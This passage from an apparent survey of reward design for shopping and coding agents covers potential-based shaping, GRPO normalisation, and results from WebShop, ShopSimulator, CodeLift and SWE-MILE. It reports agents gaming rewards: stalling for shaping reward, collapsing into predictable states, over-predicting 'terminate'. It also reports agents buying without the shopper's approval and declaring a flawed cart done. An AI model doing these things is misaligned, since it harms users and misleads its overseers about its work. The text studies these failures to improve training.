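Leaving out the discount factor can change which action is best. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the designer rewards Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent at checkout, where Φ = 0.75, is 60% sure it has the right sneakers and can reload the page indefinitely. Reloading earns 0, while buying earns 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 on average, so the agent does best to reload forever. With the correct formula, each reload earns −0.0075, and reloading forever earns −0.75 in total. Buying is then better by 0.6, the same margin as without shaping. At γ = 1 the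 two formulas are identical.

Step limits create a similar gap. An agent that stalls at checkout until it reaches the limit keeps its 0.75 unless the program deducts it. Yi and Song's theorem covers this case by treating the last permitted step as an ending with a potential of zero. The deduction then depends on how many steps remain as well as on the page, so it adds noise to the rewards of an agent that can't see the remaining step count.

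Rewards that a language model writes as code often don't meet these conditions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim the guarantee for its own generated rewards, because they lack the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for making no progress. It adds that an agent can't collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which trajectory the agent prefers.

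### Potentials supplied by language and vision models

If any potential is safe, a designer can take one from an unreliable model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this for robot-control tasks such as opening a drawer. A small vision-language model picks the image closer to the goal from each pair it is shown. A second model learns a score from these choices, and the score becomes the potential. Earlier work had used such scores directly as the reward, so wrong scores could train the agent to do the wrong task. Müller and Kudenko argue that in their method, wrong scores only reduce the gain in learning speed. They report faster learning in two sets of robot tasks, even when the vision-language model's choices were inaccurate.

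They also keep every potential below 0.9, while reaching the goal earns 1. The theorem doesn't require this limit, but the agent may need it to learn. If checkout had a potential of 1.5 in the shop example, the final step of a correct purchase would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The total reward would still be 1, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid the purchase button.

Learned potentials also change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical guarantee for a potential that stays the same over time. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) limits it to a fixed potential that depends only on the current state. Müller and Kudenko, however, cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes.

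Differences in how programs track changing potentials explain much of this disagreement. Suppose the agent enters the cart when its potential is 0.5, and an update then raises that potential to 0.6. On the next step the program must subtract 0.5, the number it has already credited, or the potentials won't cancel in the sum. If updates happen only between batches of complete attempts, the potential function stays fixed during each attempt and the problem doesn't arise. Müller and Kudenko recalculate the shaping rewards of stored experiences after each update.

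Even when intermediate rewards cancel within each attempt, training may not stabilize. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on a model's prediction of how much of a response remains. That prediction depends on the policy writing the response. If the prediction and the policy change together, the agent learns from a reward that keeps changing, and the paper concludes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly.

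Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, make a bolder claim. In their design, a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They use the score as a potential and argue that it can't change the optimal policies, however wrong it is. But their formula uses the same subgoal g for both states:

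F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

This breaks the cancellation whenever the agent switches to a new subgoal. Suppose γ = 1 and the score rises from 0 to 1 during each of three subgoals. The agent collects 3 points and keeps them, so the term works as a bonus for each completed subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first part of the formula and setting the potential to zero at the end would restore the guarantee.

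Hounwanou and colleagues tested their claim on a three-state problem with four different potentials, and the optimal policy stayed the same under all four. Because the problem involved no change of subgoal, the test could not reveal the error. The error could matter in practice because their planner was unreliable. On 20 grid-world tasks, its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions, and an average of 5.3 of the 8 subgoals in each plan matched nothing in those solutions. An agent could therefore earn bonuses for completing unnecessary subgoals.

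### Group normalisation

When all attempts in a group fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a tiny shaping reward into a large advantage. Suppose four failed attempts have shaping totals of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Their advantages are +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the same as if the first attempt had completed the task and the others had failed. Reducing the 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

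*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested how this affects agents. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent's extra reward was a tenth of the change in that score from one step to the next. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, while completing a household task in ALFWorld earned 10.

All eleven runs that kept this reward and the standard normalisation collapsed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, success in ALFWorld fell to zero by training step 85. The agent had learned to spend all 50 steps of each episode in situations where it could predict everything perfectly. Making the reward up to ten times smaller didn't help, and the advantages stayed about the same size. In WebShop with its full catalogue, the agent did about as well as with ordinary training for about 60 training steps,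 then collapsed too.

When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the ALFWorld agent's success rate reached 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO. The gain did not come from the prediction reward, since the same change without that reward gave 52.6%. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, though the success rate reached only 39.6%.

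Wang points out that the theorem doesn't cover this reward, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that a small limit on the total reward isn't enough. A valid potential could run into similar trouble in the same software, which gave each step its own shaping reward without the later ones that would cancel it. In the shop example, adding an item to the cart would look good every time, whatever happened next.

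Two other papers that use GRPO draw different conclusions about the guarantee. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images by running code, for example to zoom in on a detail. The model answers once before using the tool and once afterwards, and is rewarded for the improvement. The paper notes that this reward has the form of a potential difference, but calls the connection "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO normalises the reward across the group and a trial answer only approximates a state's value.

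Their reward also lacks the final deduction. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that is wrong before using the tool and right afterwards earns 2, while a model that was right all along earns 0, even though both end with the same correct answer. Rewarding the difference between the two scores still gave higher average accuracy on five benchmarks than rewarding their sum (72.0% against 67.5%). With the sum, the model could earn more reward by writing its answer early, which raised both scores.

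*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its shaping preserves the optimal policies under GRPO. The potential is a trained model's score for the reasoning so far, starting from zero for the bare question. The differences in potential over a response add up to the score of the finished response. This amounts to a nonzero terminal potential, so two correct responses can receive different total rewards. The shaping therefore changes the goal, although rewarding better reasoning may be desirable.

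### Policies short of the optimum

Training usually stops before the agent reaches an optimal policy. The theorem is still somewhat useful in that case, because shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. If one imperfect policy beats another without shaping, it also beats it with shaping. But shaping can change which policy training finds. Two agents whose rewards have the same optimal policies can explore different pages, learn different habits and perform differently when the computing budget runs out. Hounwanou and colleagues also distinguish how policies rank from which one training finds, and do not claim that their method outperforms others on any benchmark.

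Potential-based shaping also leaves any faults in the outcome reward uncorrected. If a shop's text matching accepts hard-soled sneakers as soft-soled ones, an agent that buys them still earns the full outcome reward, whichever potential is used.

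## Shopping agents: cart, checkout and purchase

Online shops all use much the same sequence of pages for a purchase, so a program can easily tell how far an agent has got. That makes shopping an obvious place to use milestone rewards. But an agent can reach the final page with the wrong product, so a useful reward has to depend on both the product and the page reached.

### From search to order

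Suppose the shopper in the sneaker example also wants a size 42 and asks to see the total before the agent pays. The agent searches, opens a product page, selects a colour and size, adds the shoes to the cart, opens the checkout page and places the order. With access to the shop's data, a program can check something at every stage:

| Stage | What a program can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
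| Search | The search ran and returned products | Whether any of them suits the shopper |
| Product page | Which product is open, its listed price and description | Whether the agent took the details into account |
| Options | Which size and colour the agent selected | Whether the shopper wants them, if the agent never asked |
| Cart | The product, version and quantity on each line | Whether the shopper asked for every line |
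| Checkout | The items, delivery charge and total | Whether the shopper accepts them |
| Order | The order number and the amount charged | Whether the shopper approved the purchase, and whether the goods match their description |

A designer can fill some of these gaps in a training environment. The designer usually writes each task around a known product, so the program can check whether that product appears in the search results or whether the selected size is right. On a live website, the program has only the shopper's words, which may not mention a size.

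### What reaching checkout leaves open

An agent that reaches the checkout page has put something in the cart and found the right button. If the reward depends only on the page, all of these agents earn the same amount:

| What the agent does | Problem | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the right sneakers to checkout in size 43 | Wrong size | Compare the selected version with the request |
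| Brings the right sneakers and a two-year warranty | Unwanted extra | Look for cart lines that match nothing in the request |
| Brings the right sneakers at 84 dollars, plus 12 for delivery | Total above the 90-dollar limit | Compare the final total, not the listed price, with the limit |
| Brings the right sneakers at the right price, then pays without asking | No approval | Look for the shopper's consent in the conversation |

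The price check also depends on what the shopper meant, since a limit of 90 dollars may or may not include delivery.

An episode from Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE*, a set of simulated shopping tasks, combines several of these faults. The simulated shopper wanted a 100-watt charger, an air fryer with a charcoal filter and three tank tops in size XS. The agent added the right charger, but chose an air fryer with a bamboo filter and three tops in size XL. When the shopper corrected it, the agent added two XS tops and left the three XL ones in the cart. It then said it could not find a charcoal filter, although the shop had listed one earlier. The shopper told it to skip the air fryer, but the agent left the one with the bamboo filter in the cart and declared the task done.

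If each item added to the cart earned a reward, this agent would have earned four. Ecom-RLVE instead compares the product, version and quantity on each cart line with a hidden goal. Its F1 score falls when a requested item is missing or the cart contains something extra. Other terms penalise the agent for wasting turns through its own mistakes and for recommending products it never looked up. The episode earned −0.06 in total, compared with 0.80 for an easy one-item task that the agent completed correctly. Hugging Face describes partial credit for partly correct carts, but doesn't explain why the correct charger earned almost none.

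Agents also buy things without approval. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese shopping environment built from about 1.3 million products on the Taobao marketplace, with a language model playing the shopper. In failed attempts by Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, nearly 80% of the errors at the moment of purchase were buying without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly refused. Another model, GPT-5, classified the errors, so the figure is approximate. Each of these purchases would still have produced an order confirmation.

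If checkout is treated as a potential, as in the earlier shop example, the agent loses the checkout reward after a wrong purchase, but only if the final check detects the mistake. A bonus that the agent keeps is riskier, because a large enough bonus makes hasty purchases worthwhile.

### Partial credit for the purchase

In WebShop, which has no cart or checkout page, the agent earns its only reward when it clicks "Buy". Yao and colleagues calculate it as follows:

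reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price score) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The price score is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is above it, and the type match is the multiplier that penalises the wrong type of product. Every part of the formula describes the product the agent buys, so this is partial credit, not a process reward. The agent doesn't have to find the specific product the instruction was based on. If the shopper asks for a red shirt, any red shirt that meets the requirements can score 1.

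A careless agent can score fairly well under this formula. In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested a rule that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without selecting any options. It averaged 45.6 points out of 100 but met every requirement in only 9.6% of tasks. Human experts averaged 82.1 points and met every requirement in 59.6%. Researchers have since reported much higher success rates for trained agents than for the human experts.

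ShopSimulator uses an additive reward modelled on WebShop's and compares it with a multiplicative one:

multiplicative reward = type match × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × price score

Suppose a shopper asks for two attributes and one option, the colour, and sets a price limit. The agent buys the right type of product with both attributes and within the limit, but in the wrong colour. The additive reward is (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The multiplicative reward is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

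The multiplicative reward can still give partial credit when a request has several options. If a request has four attributes and two options, an agent that gets only one option wrong earns 0.86 under the additive rule and 0.5 under the multiplicative one. The agent therefore gains more from correcting that option under the multiplicative rule (0.5 rather than 0.14). However, more attempts also score exactly 0 under this rule, especially early in training, which can leave more GRPO groups without a learning signal.

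Wang and colleagues also measured full success, which requires the purchase to match in every respect. Their results, averaged over four kinds of task, include:

| Model | Additive score | Multiplicative score | Full success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.46 | 36.58 | 32.65 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.46 | 35.65 | 31.52 |
| GLM-4.5 | 49.69 | 29.86 | 25.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.52 | 24.06 | 16.99 |
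| Qwen3-8B | 41.21 | 15.72 | 12.87 |

All five models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date. The gap between the columns is still informative because it comes largely from how the rewards treat small mistakes. GLM-4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same additive score, but GLM-4.5 fully succeeded about 1.5 times as often. Claude 4 Sonnet has the highest additive score, but GPT-5 fully succeeded slightly more often.

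### Training with each reward

The same team then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each reward. In some tasks the shopper states the whole request at once, and in others the agent has to ask questions. Some tasks also supply a profile of the shopper's preferences. The percentages of fully successful attempts were:

| Task | Before training | Additive reward | Multiplicative reward | Imitation first, then multiplicative reward |
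|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 14.13 | 28.07 | 30.19 | 38.89 |
| Conversation | 6.48 | 18.64 | 22.32 | 35.50 |
| Single request with profile | 17.24 | 32.98 | 38.37 | 57.33 |
| Conversation with profile | 13.63 | 28.44 | 28.29 | 34.35 |

The multiplicative reward led to more successes in three of the four kinds of task. In conversations with a profile, it did 0.15 percentage points worse, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent. The paper gives no range across training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Agents trained on the multiplicative reward also got higher additive scores in all four settings, so the stricter reward apparently still gave them enough feedback.

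In every setting, first training the agent to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4.1 helped more than switching from the additive to the multiplicative reward. The team collected 6,000 such attempts.

In the same experiment, a reward for reaching the end would have favoured the worse agent. On single requests with a profile, the agent trained on the additive reward chose a product in 99.77% of attempts but succeeded in only 32.98%. The agent that began with imitation chose a product in 83.08% of attempts and succeeded in 57.33%. Checking the type of product wouldn't have helped, because the category scores equal the rates of choosing a product in every training condition. The mistakes were in finer details, especially options such as size and colour.

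### Rewards for individual steps

A reward for the final purchase doesn't distinguish good searches from bad ones. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to make this distinction in *Shopping Companion* by scoring every call the agent makes to a search tool. Their agent first looks through old conversations for the shopper's preferences, such as a disliked brand, and then searches a catalogue of about 1.3 million products. They chose this design after studying 200 attempts by GPT-5, of which 69 failed. The most common faults were recommending a product without checking its attributes and combining products from different shops when a voucher required a single shop.

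Each call's score is the share of its results that are relevant. If a product search returns ten products and one is the target, the call scores 0.1. Opening the target's page scores 1. For a search of old conversations, the score is the share of retrieved sessions that contain the preferences the agent needs. No person has to label the steps, because the program already has the target product and the location of the preferences.

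However, the program averages these scores over all calls and adds the average to the reward for the whole attempt, so useful and useless searches in the same attempt still get the same credit.

The average can also reward redundant steps and penalize reasonable ones. Suppose an agent makes the ten-product search and then opens the target's page, for an average of 0.55. Opening the same page again would raise the average to 0.7, although the agent would learn nothing new. Opening a competing product to compare it, as a careful shopper might, would lower the average to 0.37. The trained agents did not seem to pad their attempts with extra calls, since the scores for tool calls reduced the average number of calls from 9.17 to 8.47.

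A 4-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation succeeded in 51.5% of test tasks. Training on rewards for the results raised this to 59.5%, and adding the scores for tool calls raised it to 63.5%. The last gain is encouraging but small. It is 4 percentage points, or eight of the 200 test tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points if the two agents' results are independent.

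Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RealWorldShop*, use a broader reward for agents that talk with a shopper over many turns:

reward = task completion + grounding + constraints + tool use − penalties

Grounding means the shop's catalogue supports what the agent says about a product. The constraints term covers the shopper's requirements. The agent loses reward for unsupported claims, invalid uses of tools, repeated searches that add nothing, and unsafe transactions, which could include a purchase the shopper never approved. Many of the terms concern the agent's conduct along the way, but a grader still combines them into one number for each attempt.

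Imitation learning followed by training with this reward raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 55% to 65%, as judged by a language model. Yang and colleagues did not test the reward's terms separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from imitation.

Adding control software to the original model raised its success rate to 71% without any training, a larger improvement than training gave. The software tracks the shopper's changing requirements, decides when to search or ask a question, and runs final checks that block unsupported claims and outdated recommendations. Combining it with the trained model raised the success rate to 82%, but removing only the final checks from this combination lowered the rate to 68%. A designer can therefore stop some mistakes while the agent is running instead of relying on a penalty to train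 them away.

### Distance to a successful purchase

*G-Skill* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures a shopping agent's progress by its distance from a purchase that meets every requirement. Counting the pages left before the "Buy" button is a poor measure, because a wrong product's page is just as close to the button as the right one's. The program merges all attempts at the same WebShop task into a map of pages and actions, then works backwards from the successful purchases to find the fewest known actions from each page to such a purchase.

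An action scores 1 if it brings the agent one step closer to success, 0 if it leaves the distance unchanged, and −2 if it takes the agent two steps further away. A product page that has never led to a successful purchase has no recorded distance, even if the agent could buy the product with one click, so a missing distance doesn't prove that the agent can't succeed from that page.

G-Skill uses these scores as advice for the agent. When the agent starts a task, the program finds similar past tasks and adds their shortest successful paths and best-scoring actions to the prompt. The reward still depends on the final purchase. If the scores were used as rewards, they would be changes in a potential equal to minus the distance.

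With a 3-billion-parameter model, this advice raised WebShop success from 62.8% under ordinary GRPO to 89.4%. The agent also had the advice during testing, so the improvement reflects better information as well as better training. Most of the improvement didn't require a map, since showing the agent one successful attempt from a similar task led to 85.3% success. Advice from randomly chosen tasks led to only 69.1%.

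G-Skill builds on GraphGPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of distance to credit each step separately during training. GraphGPO reached 73.8% without advice and 92.8% when Hou and colleagues combined it with G-Skill. Step-level credit helped in this experiment, but relevant examples helped more. The results come from 64 test tasks and one trained model per method, and the WebShop episodes lasted only three or four steps. Assigning credit to each step is easier in such short episodes than it would be in a long purchase with a cart, delivery choices and payment.

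### An action that is too easy to get right

Rewarding easy and hard steps equally can also distort training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Shop-R1* while training models to predict what real customers did next, using records of 52,137 shopping sessions. The models imitate shoppers but don't complete purchases for them.

The model predicts whether the customer will click something, type and submit text, or end the session, an action called "terminate". To be exact, it has to name the right button for a click, on a page that may have thousands of elements, or reproduce the customer's query for a search. "Terminate" has no further details to get wrong, so if every exact prediction earns the same reward, the model can earn it most easily by predicting that the customer leaves.

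The remedy was to give larger rewards for harder predictions. The model earns 0.3 for the right type of action and up to 0.2 more for filling in the required details. It can also earn up to about 1,000 for text that closely matches the real button or query. A correct "terminate" earns only 0.3, plus small rewards available for every type of action.

The 3-billion-parameter model predicted 27.72% of actions exactly with the extra weight for difficult text and 27.83% without it. But the F1 score for the type of action, which gives the three types equal importance, was 31.28% with the extra weight and only 11.70% without it. Without the weight, the model had come to favour "terminate" and rarely tried the other actions.

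The remedy only partly worked. The trained 3-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 81.84% of customer departures but only 7.39% of clicks. A 0.5-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 97.07% of departures and reached the same overall accuracy, 27.72%, mostly by predicting "terminate" too often. GRPO's normalisation may be partly responsible, because it can turn even the small reward for a correct "terminate" into a large advantage.

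A purchasing agent can easily end a task by reporting that the product is unavailable or that the website has blocked the agent. The report may be true, or it may be a way to avoid the work, so the designer needs a check that can distinguish the two.

### When the shop blocks the agent

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, judge each attempt in two ways. The process score, from 0 to 1, is the share of available points that the agent earns on a list of criteria written for the task. The outcome verdict is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

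In one of their examples, an agent finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login and the agent has no account details. The agent gets full marks for process because it did everything it could, but fails on outcome because the user still doesn't have the product. A reward for adding an item to the cart would give this agent the same score as one that never found the product.

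Outcome-only training can also discourage a blocked agent's good decisions. Suppose an agent makes the same sensible choices in four attempts, but a login page happens to block one of them. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and GRPO gives the blocked attempt an advantage of −1.5. If the login page blocks all four attempts, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing from having found the right product.

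Process credit for blocked attempts needs limits, or an agent can get credit by stopping as soon as it is blocked. Rosset and colleagues deduct process points for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after a single failed attempt, but not for login pages the agent has no credentials for, out-of-stock products or searches with no suitable results. They also write criteria that don't depend on each other, so that the agent doesn't lose points for the same early mistake at every later stage. A plain sequence of milestones does repeat the penalty, since an agent that fails to add the product to the cart also misses the checkout and order milestones.

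If the agent buys an extra that the user didn't request, such as a warranty, the attempt almost always fails on outcome but loses only some of its process points, depending on how serious the extra is. The verifier checks for extras in a separate pass over the whole attempt, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might add to a cart.

The process and outcome verdicts often differ. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of general web tasks, the verifier passed GPT-5 on process in 64.9% of attempts and on outcome in 48.6%. For Fara-7B, a smaller model from Microsoft, the figures were 25.8% and 15.8%.

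The verifier's outcome verdict was more dependable than its process verdict. In two sets of attempts labelled by people, the outcome verdict wrongly passed 1% and 8% of the failures, while an older verifier, WebVoyager's, wrongly passed 45% and 60%. The new verifier is strict, though, and also rejected about a third of the attempts that people had judged successful. Its process verdict wrongly passed 4% of failures in one set and 20% in the other. Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgement but did not train agents on them, so their results don't show how much a shopping agent would gain from this kind of process credit.

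## Coding agents: files found and tests repaired

A code repository usually comes with tests, which a program can run at any point in the agent's work. Designers can therefore measure a coding agent's progress in finer detail than a shopping agent's progress through cart and checkout pages, but the standard reward leaves out nearly all of this detail.

### What one pass or fail hides

Training tasks for bug-fixing agents usually come from real repositories in which a person has already fixed the bug. *Target tests* fail because of the bug and should pass once the agent fixes it. *Regression tests* already pass and should keep passing. The agent can run the tests it finds in the repository, but the designer hides the grading tests.

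*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard outcome reward, which is 1 if the agent's final version passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing reported bugs wherever tests exist, and adding other signals only to save computation, rank candidate fixes or stabilise training.

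Suppose a bug has 4 target tests and 200 regression tests. One agent opens the right file, repairs 3 of the target tests and breaks nothing. Another never finds the file and leaves code that doesn't compile. Both earn 0 because neither repaired all 4 target tests. The reward doesn't reflect which relevant files the agent opened, how many failing tests it repaired, how many passing tests it broke or how many compiler errors it removed. Designers have tried to reward each of these.

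### Counting the tests that pass

The simplest alternative is partial credit based on the pass rate, the share of tests that pass at the end. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with the all-or-nothing reward on self-contained programming problems. With their main model and GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but by the end the two rewards led to almost the same success rate on a single try (40.9% for pass rate, 40.6% for all-or-nothing). With 16 tries per problem, the pass-rate reward did worse (55.6% against 57.6%). A second model also did worse with it on a single try (44.2% against 46.4%).

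The pass rate did give more feedback. Among groups of attempts whose scores differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. But Li and colleagues found that a higher pass rate doesn't reliably mean a program is closer to being correct. A brute-force program can pass many tests even though its method can never pass them all, and a nearly correct program can fail many because of one small mistake. Using the pass rate for the first third of training and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward didn't reliably help either.

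Regression tests make this problem worse in a repository. In the example, an agent that changes nothing passes 200 of 204 tests, or 98.0%, so a perfect fix adds only 2 percentage points. An agent that repairs 2 target tests but breaks 10 regression tests passes 94.1%. When Xu and colleagues trained a repository agent on the raw pass rate, its performance soon collapsed. Among final versions that changed the test results, the average penalty for breaking tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. This gave the agent an incentive to leave the code alone, and 58.3% of positive advantages went to attempts that left the pass rate unchanged.

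The proposed remedy, CodeLift, gives more weight to tests that distinguish between attempts. It groups tests that the same attempts pass, and merges attempts that pass the same tests. Each test group's weight is proportional to the share of attempts, counted after merging, that fail it.

Suppose one attempt repairs 2 target tests and breaks 10 regression tests, while three others change nothing. Those three count as one, leaving two kinds of attempt. The 190 tests that every attempt passes get no weight. The 10 broken tests and the 2 repaired tests form two groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and the 2 target tests that neither kind of attempt repairs get 0.5. Both kinds of attempt therefore score 0.25, so the partial repair no longer scores lower than doing nothing.

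CodeLift also turns these scores into process rewards. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the program saves the current version of the code and later runs the hidden tests on it. The reward for the actions leading up to a change in the hidden test results is the saved version's score minus the average final score of the other attempts.

In the earlier date-parser example, only attempt A succeeded. Attempt B wrote a correct repair at step 11 but broke the file at step 18. If B ran its tests after step 11, the repair would receive 1 − 0.33 = +0.67, and the later steps 0 − 0.33 = −0.33. However, CodeLift credits the score reached, not the change in it, so if B's later edits had lowered its score only from 1 to 0.5, they would still have received +0.17.

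The team trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 4,500 tasks. These are the percentages of test tasks it solved on a single try. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that often involve several files:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0 | 12.2 |
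| All tests must pass | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Balanced pass rate | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| Balanced pass rate, with saved versions | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| CodeLift without saved versions | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| CodeLift | 38.3 | 20.2 |

The balanced pass rate is the harmonic mean of the target and regression pass rates, which is zero if the agent repairs no target tests. It prevented the collapse but did no better than the all-or-nothing reward on SWE-bench Verified. Scoring saved versions improved both reward rules by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, but required testing an average of 2.35 extra versions per attempt. Each method had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

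A test-based signal is useful only if some attempts make progress. In the software-repair experiments in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), the agents passed no hidden tests early in training, so rewarding the share of tests passed gave every attempt the same score. In CodeLift, by contrast, an average of 75.1% of groups contained attempts with different scores, compared with 47.9% under the all-or-nothing reward. Li and Shi suggest collecting a few attempts before training to see whether the proposed measure varies.

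### Two potentials in SWE-MILE

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual actions for changes in two measures of progress. The idea comes from potential-based shaping, but the method does not keep all the conditions that guarantee the extra rewards leave the goal unchanged.

The *navigation potential* measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. The relevant files come from the task's annotations or from the human fix. Each scores 0 if the agent hasn't come across it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. The potential is the average of these scores. A file keeps its highest score, so reading it again earns nothing. A failed attempt to open a file doesn't count.

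The *verification potential* depends on the hidden tests:

verification potential = p − 0.1 × [1 if any regression test is broken, otherwise 0] − 0.5b

Here p is the share of target tests the agent has repaired and b is the share of regression tests it has broken. If an edit repairs 2 of 4 target tests and breaks 10 of 200 regression tests, the potential is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375. If the agent then fixes those 10 regression tests without undoing its repairs, the potential rises to 0.5.

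The reward rules disagree about this edit:

| Measure | After the edit | With no change |
|---|---|---|
| All tests must pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| CodeLift score, in the earlier group of four | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Balanced pass rate | 0.655 | 0 |
| Verification potential | 0.375 | 0 |

The fixed penalty of 0.1 keeps a single broken test from being negligible in a large test suite, but it applies only once. Breaking the first of 200 regression tests lowers the reward by 0.1025, and breaking each further one lowers it by only 0.0025. An agent could repair one of the 4 target tests, break up to 59 regression tests, and still score higher than if it had done nothing.

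The overall potential is 0.05 times the navigation potential plus 0.2 times the verification potential, and each action earns the change it causes. A correct edit often depends on an earlier search, so earlier steps also share in later changes:

credit for a step = its own reward + 0.2 × (0.9 × next step's reward + 0.9² × the following step's reward + …)

A further term deducts 0.25 if the agent's output has the wrong format. Suppose a task has two relevant files, and the agent takes these five steps without any formatting errors:

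| Step | Navigation potential | Verification potential | Own reward | Credit with later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A search lists both files | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 2. The agent opens one | 0.6 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 3. It runs a test | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 4. It repairs 2 target tests and breaks 10 others | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| 5. It undoes the damage | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

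The test run at step 3 produces no immediate reward, but the formula gives it credit because progress came after it. A pointless command in its place would get the same credit.

The algorithm adds these credits to an outcome advantage, which is the attempt's final reward minus the average final reward of the other attempts. With 16 attempts at each task, a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.07 if one other attempt succeeded and −0.53 if eight did. In the first case, the edit at step 4 has a total of +0.01, so training makes it more likely even though the attempt failed. In the second case, the total is still negative (−0.45). Process credit therefore has the most influence on tasks that the agent rarely completes.

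### Testing the code while the agent works

To calculate the verification potential, the program has to run the hidden tests after every edit. Running them in the agent's own workspace would delay the agent, so Cui and colleagues use a second sandbox, an isolated copy of the repository. When an action changes files, the program repeats it in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent continues with its next step.

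One training run of 9,600 attempts had about four such checks per attempt. Each took about 9 seconds, including the time to repeat the action. Because most of this time overlapped with the agent's own work, the checks added only about 2 seconds to each attempt.

The method relies on repeated actions giving the same result. That usually holds for edits in a sealed sandbox, but on a live shopping site, repeating a purchase would place a second order.

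### What SWE-MILE improved

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,952 Python tasks. They measured the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four attempts at each:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
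| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |
| SWE-MILE without navigation | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE without credit to earlier steps | 61.4 | 38.3 | 94.4 |
| SWE-MILE without verification | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE without any milestone credit | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |

SWE-MILE also outperformed SWE-TRACE, the strongest alternative in the comparison, which uses a language model to score attempts (60.5% and 36.6%). Much larger models do better still, such as Claude Opus 5, which solved 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified according to the same paper's list of published results.

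The comparison with GRPO slightly overstates what the milestones contributed, because SWE-MILE also calculates the outcome advantage differently. Without any milestone credit, it beat GRPO by about 1 percentage point. Adding the milestones raised the success rate by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Test results accounted for more of this gain than file discovery did.

The agent also needed fewer turns with SWE-MILE than with GRPO, which raised the number from 79.6 to 113.5, while SWE-MILE left it almost unchanged. By contrast, the outcome-only agents that Zhu and colleagues studied improved mainly by using extra turns to recover from mistakes. Some of the difference in turns may come from how SWE-MILE scored attempts that ran out of turns but whose code passed. It reduced the reward according to how long the agent had continued after fixing the bug, whereas the version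 without milestone credit received a flat 0.6.

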